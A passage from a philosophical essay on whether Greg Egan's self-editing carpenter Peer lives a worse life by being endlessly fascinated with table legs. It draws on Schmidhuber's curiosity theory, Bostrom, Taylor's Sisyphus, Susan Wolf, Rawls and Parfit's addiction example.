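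An astronomer may watch a patch of sky for years in the hope of one event, but she chose that patch because she had some reason to expect the event, and her interest is in the event. The carpenter isn't looking for surprises. If he were, he would do better almost anywhere else, particularly since Peer modelled the pine plantation himself. And if he did find larvae in the wood, he would have discovered something interesting about larvae rather than about the wood.

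### Interest as progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has been developing a more exact version of the learning standard since the early 1990s. In his theory, something interests a learner to the extent that the learner is getting better at predicting it or compressing it (describing it more briefly). Neither a million identical lines of text nor random static is interesting for long, because the learner soon compresses the lines to almost nothing and can never compress the static. An object holds the learner's attention if it has a pattern the learner hasn't yet found but can find.

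Suppose a learner's prediction error ranges from 0 to 1, and its interest during each session is how much the error has fallen since the previous session. The learner studies table legs and, separately, a screen of static.

| Session | Error on table legs | Interest in table legs | Error on static | Interest in static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | – | 0.9 | – |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
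| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The learner ends up with no interest in the table legs because it has learned what there was to learn about them, and none in the static because it will never learn anything about it. If we add up its interest in table legs over all the sessions, everything cancels except the first and last errors, which leaves 0.9 minus 0.1, or 0.8. The total would still be 0.8 after a million more sessions. By this measure, an endless supply of table legs offers only a finite amount of interest, which the learner can't increase by wanting more.

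This limit applies to a subject with a fixed stock of patterns. *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016) quotes Schmidhuber's remark that there are at least two ways of having fun. A learner can find a better way to compress the data it already has, or it can act to produce new data and then learn to compress that. Someone who writes operas can keep producing new data, and so in principle can the carpenter, by making violins.

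Interest in Schmidhuber's sense depends on progress, but several curiosity programs of the 2010s rewarded error instead. They rewarded an agent, meaning a program that learns by acting, for failing to predict what it saw next, on the theory that an agent predicts badly where it hasn't yet explored. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues tested such an agent in a simulated maze that contained a television, and gave it an action that switched the channel at random. The agent became much slower at learning to reach the goal, because it could get a steady reward from changing channels. On longer runs, some agents did reach the goal. But a learner rewarded only for raw error would watch the static in the table for ever, because it would get 0.9 a session from the static and only 0.1 from the table legs.

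Researchers have since found several ways around the noisy television problem. Later in 2018, Burda and colleagues published *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, in which the agent no longer tries to predict what comes next, so random changes of picture don't count as errors in themselves. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained several predictors at once and rewarded the agent where their predictions differed. On static, the predictors all settle on the same average prediction, and the reward fades. Kim and colleagues (2020) returned to rewarding progress in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*. In *MAGELLAN*, by Gaven and colleagues (2025), an agent built on a language model estimates its own learning progress and uses the estimates to choose among a very large number of goals.

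We count the agent's fascination with the television as a clear failure because the engineers wanted the agent to explore, and the television stopped it. Nobody needs the carpenter to explore. Schmidhuber's theory counts against him only if we add that interest ought to follow progress even in a mind that nobody built to explore, and the theory gives no reason to think so.

It also classifies some ordinary cases badly. I can make steady progress at memorising a bus timetable even if the timetable doesn't deserve much of my interest. Ziesche and Yampolskiy note that people find many novelties boring, and that one person may enjoy a novelty that bores another. Conversely, people go back to a painting or a song they know by heart. Ziesche and Yampolskiy therefore distinguish "novelty fun", which comes from turning information into knowledge for the first time, from "process fun", which comes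 from the way the mind does this and can recur with familiar material. Someone who looks at a painting again in a different mood has process fun. Euler did too, in their view, when he found a new proof that there are infinitely many primes, a fact Euclid had proved some two thousand years before.

They represent fun as a function of two inputs, a mind and a piece of information. The function is true if the mind can make sense of the information and either has never done so before or considers the process fun. This allows for paintings and songs, but also for the carpenter's table legs. Because the exoself has made him consider turning them fun, the function is true for him every time. Their example of an activity with no fun in it is cleaning the dishes, but the exoself could make him consider that fun too.

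If the learning standard counts only what a mind has yet to learn, the carpenter fails it, and so does the man who listens to his favourite song for the hundredth time. Both would pass if it also counted what a mind enjoys going over again. It is probably better to keep the strict version and apply it only to fascination, since the man with the song isn't trying to find anything out. If he played nothing else all day, every day, we would start to have doubts about him too.

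### Bostrom in 1997 and 2024

In his 1997 post, Bostrom rejected the idea behind all these standards, that an object could merit interest whoever was looking at it. He wrote that facts are interesting only "for" somebody in a certain situation. On his view, academic journals can rely on referees because people in the same field tend to find the same things interesting, not because referees detect a further property of the papers. He guessed that the feeling of interest comes from activity in a fairly small region of the brain. Understanding a formula can trigger it in a physicist, but in principle an electrode could too. Evolution determined what naturally triggers the feeling, according to what helped our ancestors survive on the savanna. He therefore saw no reason why people couldn't replace the present trigger with any other, including one that makes every idea highly interesting.

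Three days later, in *Re: Infinite boredom?* (1997), he answered a reader's objections. He wrote that what is interesting is a contingent fact about the psychology of humans and other animals, not "a metaphysical truth". He compared curiosity to anger, which once served people well but now often works less well than calm deliberation. Curiosity might also become less useful as people learned more about which lines of research were likely to succeed. He suggested that, since art tends to be useless, it might be a good idea to rewire ourselves to lose interest in it and get the same pleasure by other means.

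Most of this concerns what causes interest, not what merits it. An electrode could make someone interested in a blank wall that doesn't merit interest. The comparison with anger has a similar problem. Anger at a real insult can be fitting when it is useless, so even if curiosity about art were useless, that would be the wrong kind of reason to think art is dull. To reach his conclusion about metaphysical truth, Bostrom still has to show that because our interests evolved, there is nothing for them to be right or wrong about.

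He also said we should rewire away our interest in art "[u]nless, of course, we think that art is valuable in itself". That is a large exception, because the people who object to Peer mostly think that some things are valuable in themselves and that table legs are not among them, or rank low.

Twenty-seven years later, Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagined a "solved world" in which human labour has no practical use and human nature "becomes fully malleable". According to reviewers, people in that world could abolish boredom but not boringness, and Peer is the example of a man whose life is boring even though he isn't bored. That sounds like a reversal, but Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes the book as open-ended, trying out ideas and hedging on several key questions, so we shouldn't read a doctrine into every remark.

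Some of its remarks do use the language of premise 2. In a passage quoted by steve.blog (2024), Bostrom predicts that "objective interestingness" will probably peak around the time people develop superintelligent machines. It might stay very high for a decade or so and then fall far below even the more stagnant periods of history, because people may already have made the most important discoveries. The blog argues that this forecast is false because new ideas combine old ones and the number of combinations grows without limit. Porter's worry applies here too, since most of those combinations may not be worth having.

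Bostrom seems to be measuring the importance of what is left to discover here, which differs from how much an individual has left to learn, a measure he discusses elsewhere in the book. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes him ruefully telling his audience that his lectures probably can't give them as much interestingness as the toy xylophone they received when they turned one. A toy xylophone has no importance to the history of the world, but nearly everything about it is new to a one-year-old. The same experience can therefore rate high on one measure and low on the other. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) reports that after the book's many pages on interestingness, its author was sure only that he was confused about which kind he valued.

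Importance would be a poor standard for premise 2 in any case. Table legs rank low in importance, but so do old friends and nearly everything else in an ordinary good life. Peer's results in group theory might rank high even if nobody ever read them, though he could have produced them without any interest in the subject.

Bostrom doesn't think a life needs endless novelty. He suggests that a few decades of study might exhaust what a person can get from Shakespeare, but that the enjoyment of a cup of tea is "quite renewable". The 162,330th cup, drunk on someone's 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one from a century earlier. The number is almost certainly an allusion to Peer, whose warehouse holds 162,329 table legs, and Peer could object that carpentry deserves the same treatment as tea. But Bostrom is describing the value of enjoyment, which he contrasts with the value of interestingness.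 People can enjoy tea without finding it fascinating, and a little over two cups a day from birth leaves plenty of time for other things. The comparison would help Peer if he turned one leg every morning with the same mild pleasure and then went to see Kate.

Elsewhere Bostrom considers a life in which no further growth is possible and asks, "How objectively boring would such a condition be?" He replies that we should picture something that could resemble a "living kaleidoscope" rather than monotony. It would produce an endless series of new patterns from fixed rules, the same at one level and inexhaustibly rich at others. He and Yudkowsky seem to disagree here. Someone who has worked out how the mirrors in a kaleidoscope produce the symmetry can't predict where the next beads will fall, but she won't learn anything from finding out. Her interest should drop to zero by Schmidhuber's measure,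 as it would with static, and by Yudkowsky's the patterns look uncomfortably like pixels in different colours. Many people would still choose the kaleidoscope over the lathe, which suggests that they care about variety as well as learning.

Bostrom's earlier and later views may be compatible. Even in 1997 he wrote of the "objective correlates" of curiosity, and listed diversity, information and novelty. A life can lack these however the person living it feels. If boringness is only this lack, Peer can't get rid of it by editing his feelings, and Bostrom could have agreed in 1997. But then calling Peer's life boring only describes it, and someone could accept the description and still ask what is wrong with a life that lacks diversity. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that table legs don't merit his fascination. Astral Codex Ten goes further still and describes the worry as that happy feelings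 in such a world might be "objectively wrong and contemptible". That is the reviewer's wording, and it includes a judgement about Peer that boringness alone wouldn't justify.

### Forgetting the table leg

If interest depends on what a mind has yet to learn, one way to make a table leg more interesting without changing it is to improve the mind. According to Astral Codex Ten, Bostrom suggests that people who ran out of art could adjust their criteria a little to notice ever finer distinctions. A wine taster does something similar when she trains her palate. If Peer gave himself eyes that could follow the cells in the grain, he would have more to learn from the wood. His fascination would last longer, perhaps much longer, but it would not be endless unless there were always more to see.

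Another way is to damage the mind. Suppose the learner in the table erases everything it knows about table legs after session 6. Its error goes back up to 0.9, then falls to 0.1 again over the next five sessions, and the learner collects another 0.8 of interest. It can repeat this as often as it likes, so its total interest no longer has a limit. Similarly, a carpenter who wiped his memory every year would start each year learning as fast as any apprentice, and his interest in table legs would never be more than they deserved given how little he knew about them.

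This doesn't help the permanent carpenter, who remembers every table leg he has made. He belongs in the bottom row of the table, where interest should have stopped and only his edited rewards keep it going. But the forgetful carpenter's fascination seems to stay warranted forever, even though he has the same warehouse and the same lathe.

One reply is that counting 0.8 of progress for each cycle leaves out the step where the error rose from 0.1 to 0.9. If learning counts as progress, unlearning should count as lost progress, so each cycle of learning and erasing adds up to zero. With the erasures included, his total progress over his whole life can never be more than 0.9.

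Ziesche and Yampolskiy observe that watching a film again can be fun when we have forgotten the plot, though relearning the vocabulary of a neglected language may only be frustrating. We don't usually think worse of the second viewing because the viewer forgot the first. But she didn't destroy her memory in order to enjoy the film again, and she has presumably learned other things in the meantime. The objection to relearning is strongest when someone erases what he knows so that he can learn it again and do nothing else.

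The forgetful carpenter could also deny that the account is his. Ziesche and Yampolskiy represent a mind as a string of digits, and an erasure changes the string. If the mind that wakes up each January is a new one, it has never turned a table leg before, and the lessons it repeats are its predecessor's. Yudkowsky considered a similar break in identity when he imagined that fully understanding intelligence might spoil all novelty for him. He thought he could escape only by cutting out that knowledge and all the memories that led to it, which would more or less destroy his existence as Eliezer. Peer, who already thinks of himself as a series of people, might not mind. But on this view the edit produces a series of carpenters who each live for a year, and none of them gets an endless life of fitting interest.

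In a 2025 interview, Bostrom suggested almost the opposite policy. He said that in a very long life "Ignorance might become a scarce commodity", and that people might want to save some mysteries for later, as they would save a rare bottle of champagne for a special occasion (Bi, 2025, *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*). Someone who postpones a discovery makes it only once and keeps it afterwards, whereas the forgetful carpenter has to forget the same discovery every year before making it again.

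Memory erasure therefore makes Peer's interest merited from one day to the next, but it doesn't let him go on learning in the workshop forever. It does mean premise 2 has to change. "However the agent is wired" is too strong, because memory and eyesight are wiring too, and changing them can change how much interest a table leg merits from a particular mind. The learning standard supports the narrower claim that once a mind has learned what it can from an object, it can't make the object merit further fascination just by changing how rewarding it finds it. That claim still covers Peer, because the exoself changed what he found rewarding when it sent him to the lathe.

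## Whether a life absorbed in trivial things goes worse

Premise 3 is that lifelong absorption in something trivial makes a life go worse. Merely overrating something need not do so. The carpenter may be none the worse for finding table legs far more fascinating than they merit, just as a man can overrate his local football team for fifty years without harm. Philosophers have debated the premise mainly through the example of Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill forever, though it rolled back down each time.

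In "The Meaning of Life", the last chapter of his *Good and Evil* (1970), Richard Taylor imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones. Thaddeus Metz, quoted in Moncavo (2020), thinks contemporary philosophers have probably read this chapter more than any other discussion of life's meaning.

Taylor first argues that Sisyphus's original punishment is meaningless because nothing comes of the work. The effort isn't the problem, since his existence would be just as meaningless if the stone were a pebble. Giving him a different stone each time wouldn't help either. The work would have a point if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple. After the injection, the stones still roll back, and at this stage Taylor says that the activity hasn't gained any meaning, though it now has a meaning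 for Sisyphus.

Taylor then compares the two improvements. If Sisyphus finishes the temple, he has nothing left to do but look at it for eternity, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". The injected Sisyphus always has something to do that he wants to do, and Taylor concludes that this may be the only kind of meaning anyone could crave. He sees the same pattern in the glow-worms of New Zealand's caves, which spend months trapping insects to become adults that live for a day or two, and in people, who raise families so that their children can do the same. Hardly anything people build lasts, but Taylor thinks what matters is their will to build it, so the meaning of life comes "from within us".

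If Taylor is right, the permanent carpenter's life has all the meaning a life can have. But the temple example shows only that a finished achievement isn't enough for someone with nothing left to do, and Sisyphus could build a second temple. Taylor writes that what counts is being able to begin "a new task, a new castle", and someone who keeps building new castles isn't much like Sisyphus rolling the same stone. Before he took up the lathe, Peer was more like the castle builder.

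The injection also looks merciful because the gods have already condemned Sisyphus to roll the stone, and his only alternative to loving it is the misery of hating it. Nobody condemned Peer to the lathe, and the exoself could have made him just as happy writing comic operas. So one can agree that the injection benefits Sisyphus and still think that the exoself's change did not benefit Peer.

Taylor later defended a more demanding view. In *The Meaning of Life (III)*, an article for *Philosophy Now*, he says that lives are meaningful only if they are creative. That view would presumably put the operas above the table legs. Moncavo attributes it to a "second Taylor" and raises several objections.

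### Wanting a thing and seeing a point in it

David Wiggins replied to the earlier Taylor in his 1976 lecture *Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life*. Taylor held that everything looks equally pointless from the outside, while from the inside a person's will gives her activities their point. Wiggins thinks this misdescribes the view from the inside. A person deciding what to do looks for reasons beyond what she wants, and often she couldn't carry on unless she thought she had some. If she decided that her work was worth doing only because she happened to want to do it, she might well stop wanting to.

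Wiggins describes a farmer who grows corn to feed hogs, so that he can buy more land to grow more corn to feed more hogs. The farmer may be keen on all of it, but each step only serves the next. The carpenter isn't quite in this position, because he likes table legs for themselves, though that might not explain why he needs two hundred thousand of them.

Egan's novel supports Wiggins to some extent, since Peer invents a past as a naturalist that gives him something like a reason to care about beetles and settles his unease. But the exoself could also have removed the unease. Wiggins describes how humans deliberate, and a mind that can edit itself could stop deliberating that way.

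The philosopher Susan Wolf, in *Life, meaning of*, summarises Wiggins's account of value as "nonsubjective but anthropocentric". On such an account, what is worth doing depends on what human beings are like, but no individual can make turning table legs worthwhile just by wanting to do it.

Joel Feinberg accepted more of Taylor's conclusion. In *Absurd self-fulfillment* (1980), he argued that a life can be both absurd and fulfilled. He took fulfilment to mean living out one's nature. Nearly everyone shares part of that nature, such as the disposition to talk and make friends, and part of it is peculiar to the individual.

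On this account, whether Sisyphus is fulfilled depends on what the gods' injection does. Taylor describes an obsession that lets up only for a moment before Sisyphus becomes restless again. That sounds like an itch, and scratching an itch isn't fulfilling. But the injection might give Sisyphus a new nature, with talents and enthusiasms that he uses fully in rolling stones, and then he might count as fulfilled. The permanent carpenter is closer to this second Sisyphus. Once he had spent enough centuries at the lathe, it would be hard to say what else his individual nature could be. He would still be neglecting the dispositions he shares with other people, unless he had deleted those too.

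In *Is that all there is?*, Smith (2006) rejects Feinberg's suggestion that fulfilment can save an absurd life from being tragic. He also argues that human life as such may well be absurd, an idea Feinberg considered incoherent. If human life as such is absurd, absurdity alone can't explain why the carpenter's life is worse than anyone else's.

### Attraction and worth

In Wolf's own view, meaning requires both the desire that Taylor considered enough and an object that deserves it. She presented this view in the 1997 paper *Happiness and Meaning* and developed it in her 2007 lectures, *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*. In her words, "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". The person must also be able to do something about what she loves. A soldier with no interest in his valuable work doesn't meet this standard. Neither does someone who happily smokes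 pot all day, copies out *War and Peace* by hand or lives for her pet goldfish.

A person's love for an activity also has to be connected to the activity's worth. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's stone happens to scare away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community. He neither knows nor cares, so she doesn't think his life is any more meaningful. By the same reasoning, Kate couldn't give Peer's life meaning by finding a city that was short of furniture unless he cared whether the people there had tables.

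Wolf can think of only two ways the injection could make stone-rolling fulfilling. It might delude Sisyphus into seeing something in the work that isn't there. Or it might reduce his intelligence and imagination, so that he no longer notices how dull the work is or thinks of better things to do. Either way, she says, he is worse off in at least one respect.

The carpenter doesn't fit either description very well. He knows how many legs he has made and that the exoself chose table legs at random. He is as intelligent as he was when he proved theorems, and he remembers proving them. Wolf could reply that he must still be deluded, because she thinks finding something fulfilling involves seeing it as independently good in some way. A perfectly ripe peach can give intense pleasure, but she wouldn't call eating it fulfilling. So if the carpenter thinks his table legs are worth an eternity of work,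 he is mistaken, and if he doesn't, he isn't fulfilled in her sense.

A carpenter could accept that he isn't fulfilled. He could say that he enjoys the lathe as other people enjoy peaches and never wants to stop, without claiming that the work is valuable. Wolf would deny that his life was meaningful, but she couldn't accuse him of a mistake. Peer is open to that charge, because he expects Kate to see what is good about the wood.

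Wolf doesn't decide whether the fulfilled Sisyphus is better off than the bored one. She reports that people who agree with John Stuart Mill that it is better to be a dissatisfied human being than a satisfied pig may think the injection makes his fate worse, while others will think that since he has to roll the stone anyway, he may as well enjoy it. She treats meaning as one ingredient of a good life, alongside happiness, and doubts that there is always an answer to whether a life with more meaning or one with more pleasure is better for someone. Her view therefore supports a modest version of premise 3, on which the carpenter's life lacks something good, but it doesn't show that he would be better off bored.

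### Who decides what is worth it

Wolf writes that "no one in particular" gets to say which projects have worth. She thinks people can improve their judgements by comparing experiences and listening to criticism, though they will always be fallible. Useful activities seem to her more likely to have worth than useless ones, and challenging activities more likely than mechanical ones. She expects almost anything that many people have long valued to be valuable.

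Woodwork does well by this standard. Wolf's list of people whose pursuit of excellence seems valuable includes a cabinetmaker, along with a runner, a cellist and a pastry chef. The objection to the carpenter is that table legs take up too much time and energy. Wolf makes the same objection to copying out *War and Peace*, admitting that an extra copy may be worth something, but not enough to justify the copyist's effort when he could be doing so much else. This fits the earlier finding that the limit on interest in table legs should apply to the share of a life they take up.

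Wolf admits that she has no satisfactory account of the value she relies on. It can't consist in a community's approval, since whole societies can be wrong. Defining valuable things as those a well-informed and sensitive judge would value doesn't help much either. If the judge's response makes a thing valuable, it isn't clear why an imaginary person's opinion should count for more than a real one's, and if the judge only detects value, we still don't know what value is. Wolf calls this an unsolved problem, or a cluster of them. Harry Frankfurt avoids it by rejecting her requirement that what a person loves be worthy of love.

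Even if the carpenter's life lacks worth, he may wonder why he should care. Wolf answers that people want to be able to see their lives as valuable from a point of view other than their own, partly because they don't want to be alone. Merely feeling that their lives are valuable in this way doesn't satisfy the want, just as imagining company doesn't give a lonely person any. But the carpenter could have the exoself delete the want. Wolf says only that such interests are pervasive, not that every possible mind must have them.

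She has another answer that doesn't depend on the want. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* explains her view that people who live only for their own satisfaction act as if their own happiness were all that mattered, though they are insignificant in the world as a whole. The carpenter would still be insignificant after deleting the want. But he could object that he cares about table legs and hardly ever thinks about his own happiness.

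### The woman with the goldfish

Wolf's 2010 book of the lectures includes comments by other scholars, two of whom doubt that her account needs objective value at all. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly says that the normal adult who is fully satisfied by keeping a goldfish "does not exist". In her view, people who claim to live for their pets tend to have false beliefs about them, such as that only the cat understands them. They also have ordinary human needs that a pet can't meet. The goldfish keeper isn't learning or getting better at anything, and she has no human friends. If she insists that she is fulfilled, Arpaly wonders whether she is depressed and has forgotten what fulfilment feels like.

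Arpaly contrasts her with a child who has a severe intellectual disability and learns, with great effort, to look after a goldfish. He is working at the limit of his abilities, and other people come to see the fish and praise him. Caring for the goldfish can make his life more meaningful because it gives him what an adult could get only from a bigger project.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt makes a similar point using the example of a student who loved riding horses. She could name famous horses from past centuries, she had chosen her university for its riding team, and most of her close friends were "horse friends". Haidt calls this vital engagement, in which a person becomes absorbed in an activity and gradually builds knowledge and relationships around it. He doubts that people develop this kind of engagement with racing lawn mowers or sitting on flagpoles. He also worries that a theory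 of objective value might imply that his student's riding horses in circles is meaningless.

Wolf observes that on these accounts fulfilment is more than a feeling. If human beings need love, then a fulfilling life must contain love, and believing that one is loved is not enough. Kate could use this to criticise Peer without ranking his hobbies, since at the lathe he uses very little of his mind and sees nobody.

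But the exoself can produce the person who Arpaly says doesn't exist. If the carpenter deleted his need for company and reduced his abilities until making table legs challenged him, he would be in much the same position as the child with the goldfish. Arpaly's criticism would then no longer apply, just as the functional criticism of boredom stopped applying once he had deleted all his other goals. Anyone who thinks this more thorough edit would make matters worse must object to something other than unmet needs.

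Psychologists have tested how ordinary people judge such lives. Prinzing, De Freitas and Fredrickson (2021), in *The Ordinary Concept of a Meaningful Life*, ran six experiments with 2,539 participants. They asked participants how meaningful other people's lives were, and varied how those people felt and what their lives were objectively like, such as how they affected others. In the first two experiments, feelings of interest and fulfilment made a life seem more meaningful, and objective conditions had an independent effect. In the next two, positive feelings made a life seem more meaningful even when they came from a senseless activity such as copying out the dictionary by hand. In the last two, participants didn't think the lives of people who did morally bad things were meaningful, even if those people felt fulfilled.

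These results don't fully support Taylor or Wolf. Taylor thinks the will to do something is enough to make a life meaningful, but the participants also cared about what the activity achieved. Wolf thinks fulfilment from a worthless activity doesn't make a life meaningful, but the participants thought the contented copyist's fulfilment added some meaning. They would probably think the same of the carpenter's, since making table legs is at worst senseless, not wicked. Because the experiments only examine what people mean by a meaningful life, they can't settle whether the carpenter is missing anything.

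### The man who counts grass

A life might lack meaning and still go very well for the person living it. John Rawls considers such a life in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagines an intelligent man who supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Philosophers often use this example to argue against theories that tie a person's good to his own desires.

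Rawls accepted this result. He thought we would be surprised to meet the man and would first look for another explanation, perhaps that he was neurotic and counted grass to avoid other people. But Rawls held that if the man can't enjoy anything else, and there is no feasible way to change him, then a rational plan for his life will centre on counting grass, and doing so is good for him.

The case would surprise Rawls because he believed that people tend to enjoy using their abilities, and to enjoy it more as the abilities develop or the task becomes more complex. This is a claim about human psychology, so a man who prefers counting grass to mathematics is an exception to it but hasn't failed to meet a standard. Peer can make himself an exception whenever he likes, because the exoself can attach the same enjoyment to any activity. The tendency therefore gives him no reason to prefer operas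 to table legs. Rawls's verdict on the grass-counter was also about making the best of a condition that nobody could alter, whereas Peer could change within hours.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart considered a more extreme case in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). Drawing on the experiments on rats, he imagined a man of the future with separate electrodes in his skull for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. Smart didn't want ethics to lead to people spending hours operating a switch. He was inclined to say that people were made for higher things, though he knew that they evolved by natural selection and weren't made for any purpose.

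He explained that "happy" is partly a term of approval. When we call a man happy, we mean that he is contented and enjoys himself, but we also express a favourable attitude to that sort of contentment, including having it ourselves. Two people could therefore agree on everything the electrode operator feels and still disagree about whether he is happy. Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe found some evidence for this in *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (2011). People were less willing to call a woman happy if she led a bad life, even when the researchers described her as feeling good. So when Kate doubts that Peer is really happy, she may only be expressing her distaste for living as he does.

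### Enjoyment and what deserves it

G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that the value of an enjoyment depends on its object, and that pleasure by itself, however intense, has at most slight value. He held that a whole can be worth much more or much less than the sum of its parts. In his view, a beautiful object that nobody sees has little value, and so does bare consciousness, but enjoying a beautiful object is one of the best things there is. He thought that enjoying something evil, such as another person's pain, is itself an evil.

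Smart tested Moore's view by imagining a universe whose only conscious being delights in the torments he wrongly believes others are suffering. Moore's view implies that this universe is worse than one in which the imagined suffering makes him sad. Smart preferred the universe with the happy sadist, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody he can harm.

Table legs are neither evil nor especially beautiful, so on Moore's theory the carpenter's enjoyment would probably have just the slight value of pleasure alone. That supports the version of premise 3 about the world. Moore didn't believe in a separate kind of goodness that belongs to one person, so he would have said only that the world is worse for containing the carpenter's life instead of a better one.

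Fred Feldman, in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), adapts the idea to well-being. In his attitudinal hedonism, the pleasure that matters is an attitude, such as being pleased that the leg has come out straight, rather than a sensation. In the plain form of the theory, the more of this pleasure a life contains, the better it is for the person living it. In the desert-adjusted form, a pleasure counts for more if its object deserves enjoyment and for less if it doesn't.

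The simplest way to make the adjustment is to multiply enjoyment by desert. Suppose that desert runs from 0 to 1, table legs have a desert of 0.1, and the carpenter gets 10 units of enjoyment a day. His day is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1. If a comic opera has a desert of 1, a single unit of enjoyment in opera is worth as much as his day at the lathe. His day is worth 9 units less than that of someone who enjoys opera as much as he enjoys carpentry, and this loss recurs every day for as long as he lives, as premise 4 requires.

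The result depends on where the scale begins. Suppose we agree only that table legs rank a tenth of the way up from the least deserving thing to the most deserving, and that a day of boredom is worth −2.

| Range of desert | Desert of table legs | Value of a day at the lathe | Compared with a bored day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 better |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 7.5 better |
| −1 to 1 | −0.8 | −8 | 6 worse |

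On the first two scales, the exoself benefits a bored man. On the last it harms him, and the more he enjoys the lathe, the greater the harm. It seems wrong to give making table legs a negative value, which would suit torture better. But if we decide that trivial things can never score below zero, we assume from the start that enjoying them can't make a life worse than an empty one.

A single number also can't represent the idea that table legs merit some interest but not endless interest. We could instead let desert fall as the day goes on. If the first hour at the lathe has a desert of 1 and the other nine have 0.1, and each hour brings one unit of enjoyment, the day is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Someone who turned legs for an hour and then went to see friends would lose nothing. This models premise 2 better, but the numbers only record judgements we have already made, and a plain hedonist could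 just as consistently set every desert at 1.

### The hedonist's reply

The best-known objection to hedonism doesn't help Kate. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would make people believe they were writing great novels and making friends while they floated in a tank. Many people wouldn't plug in, because they want to do these things and not just experience doing them. But Peer isn't deceived about what he is doing at the lathe, because he knows that the table legs he is turning and the workshop around him are simulated.

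The hedonist still has to explain why the carpenter's life seems so bad to so many people if it isn't. She can begin by suggesting that they imagine side effects. Anyone we have met who did one trivial thing all day was probably lonely or unwell, or would regret it later, so we may keep assuming these troubles even after a philosopher tells us there aren't any. Arpaly's claim that the contented goldfish keeper doesn't exist suggests how strong this assumption is.

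People who depend on one another also have good reason to look down on anyone absorbed in something useless, since a neighbour who counts blades of grass all summer won't help with the harvest. Communities would therefore teach contempt for such a life whether or not it was bad for the person living it, and people could easily keep that contempt in a world like Peer's, where nobody needs his help.

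Our own boredom also affects how we judge the carpenter's life. We imagine ourselves at the lathe with our own tastes, and by the tenth leg we want to leave, though he doesn't want to. The thought of making 162,329 legs is tedious to us, but he works on one leg at a time and loves it.

The hedonist can also argue that misplaced joy should count in full because misplaced misery does. Suppose the exoself made Peer grieve terribly over every chipped table leg. Chipped table legs merit hardly any grief, but nobody would say that his suffering therefore counted for only a tenth as much. Moore can reply that intense pain is a great evil by itself, while intense pleasure is at most a slight good. But someone who hadn't already accepted premise 3 would have little reason to treat pain and pleasure so differently.

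This is a good case, but it doesn't explain everything. Peer's comic operas were as useless as his table legs, and he staged most of them with puppets, so he may have been just as lonely. Yet the operas seem a much better way to spend a few decades. Imagined loneliness and uselessness can't explain the difference, because both pursuits have them. Our own boredom might explain it, since most of us would tire of turning table legs sooner than of writing operas. That explanation is hard to test, because the activities we find boring to imagine are mostly the ones a defender of premise 2 would call boring.

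Suppose Kate could secretly set Peer's exoself for his next seventy-six years, and he would enjoy operas and table legs equally. If only Peer's interests counted, a hedonist would have no reason to prefer either. Many people would choose the operas for his sake, which suggests that they accept some version of premise 3. How strong a version depends on how much of his enjoyment they would sacrifice for him to enjoy operas instead. If table legs have a desert of 0.1 and operas have a desert of 1, Kate should choose the operas even if they gave him only 1.1 units of enjoyment a day instead of 10. Probably few people who pity the carpenter would take away nearly nine-tenths of his enjoyment.

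## Whether satisfying made-to-order desires adds value

The permanent carpenter wants to make table legs, and he makes them every day forever. According to premise 4, these satisfactions don't make up for whatever his life has lost. That is puzzling if well-being is simply getting what one wants, because an agent could then improve its life by wanting what it already has. The carpenter has to work to satisfy his desire, but an agent that strongly wanted seven to be a prime number would get what it wanted without doing anything. Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, argues that such easy satisfactions are a problem for desire theories, which need some principle for combining satisfactions into a score for a whole life.

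### Parfit's drug

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it will become very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You always will, because Parfit gives you ample supplies. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your day goes on as before. Parfit supposes that you would rather not become an addict and would always regret having become one, but that both the preference and the regret would be weaker than the morning desire.

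Parfit calls a theory summative if it gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled desire a negative one, according to the desire's strength, and adds them up. Suppose that satisfying your craving with an injection counts for 10 each day, and your unfulfilled wish to be free of the craving counts for −1. On this theory, you are 9 better off every day, or 3,285 a year. Parfit finds it implausible that the injections make your life any better.

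He prefers a theory that counts only global preferences, which are preferences about one's whole life or about a part of it considered as a whole. You already considered the morning cravings when you decided you would rather not be an addict, so a global theory doesn't count them again. You would prefer not to be an addict whether or not he injects you, so on this theory the drug is bad for you.

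On a summative theory, every finished table leg improves the carpenter's life, and the exoself can improve it further by making him want the legs more. On a global theory, his life isn't obviously bad either, because he has none of the addict's regrets. When he considers his life as a whole, he wants to spend it turning table legs. Peer also approves of the arrangement in which the exoself keeps giving him new passions.

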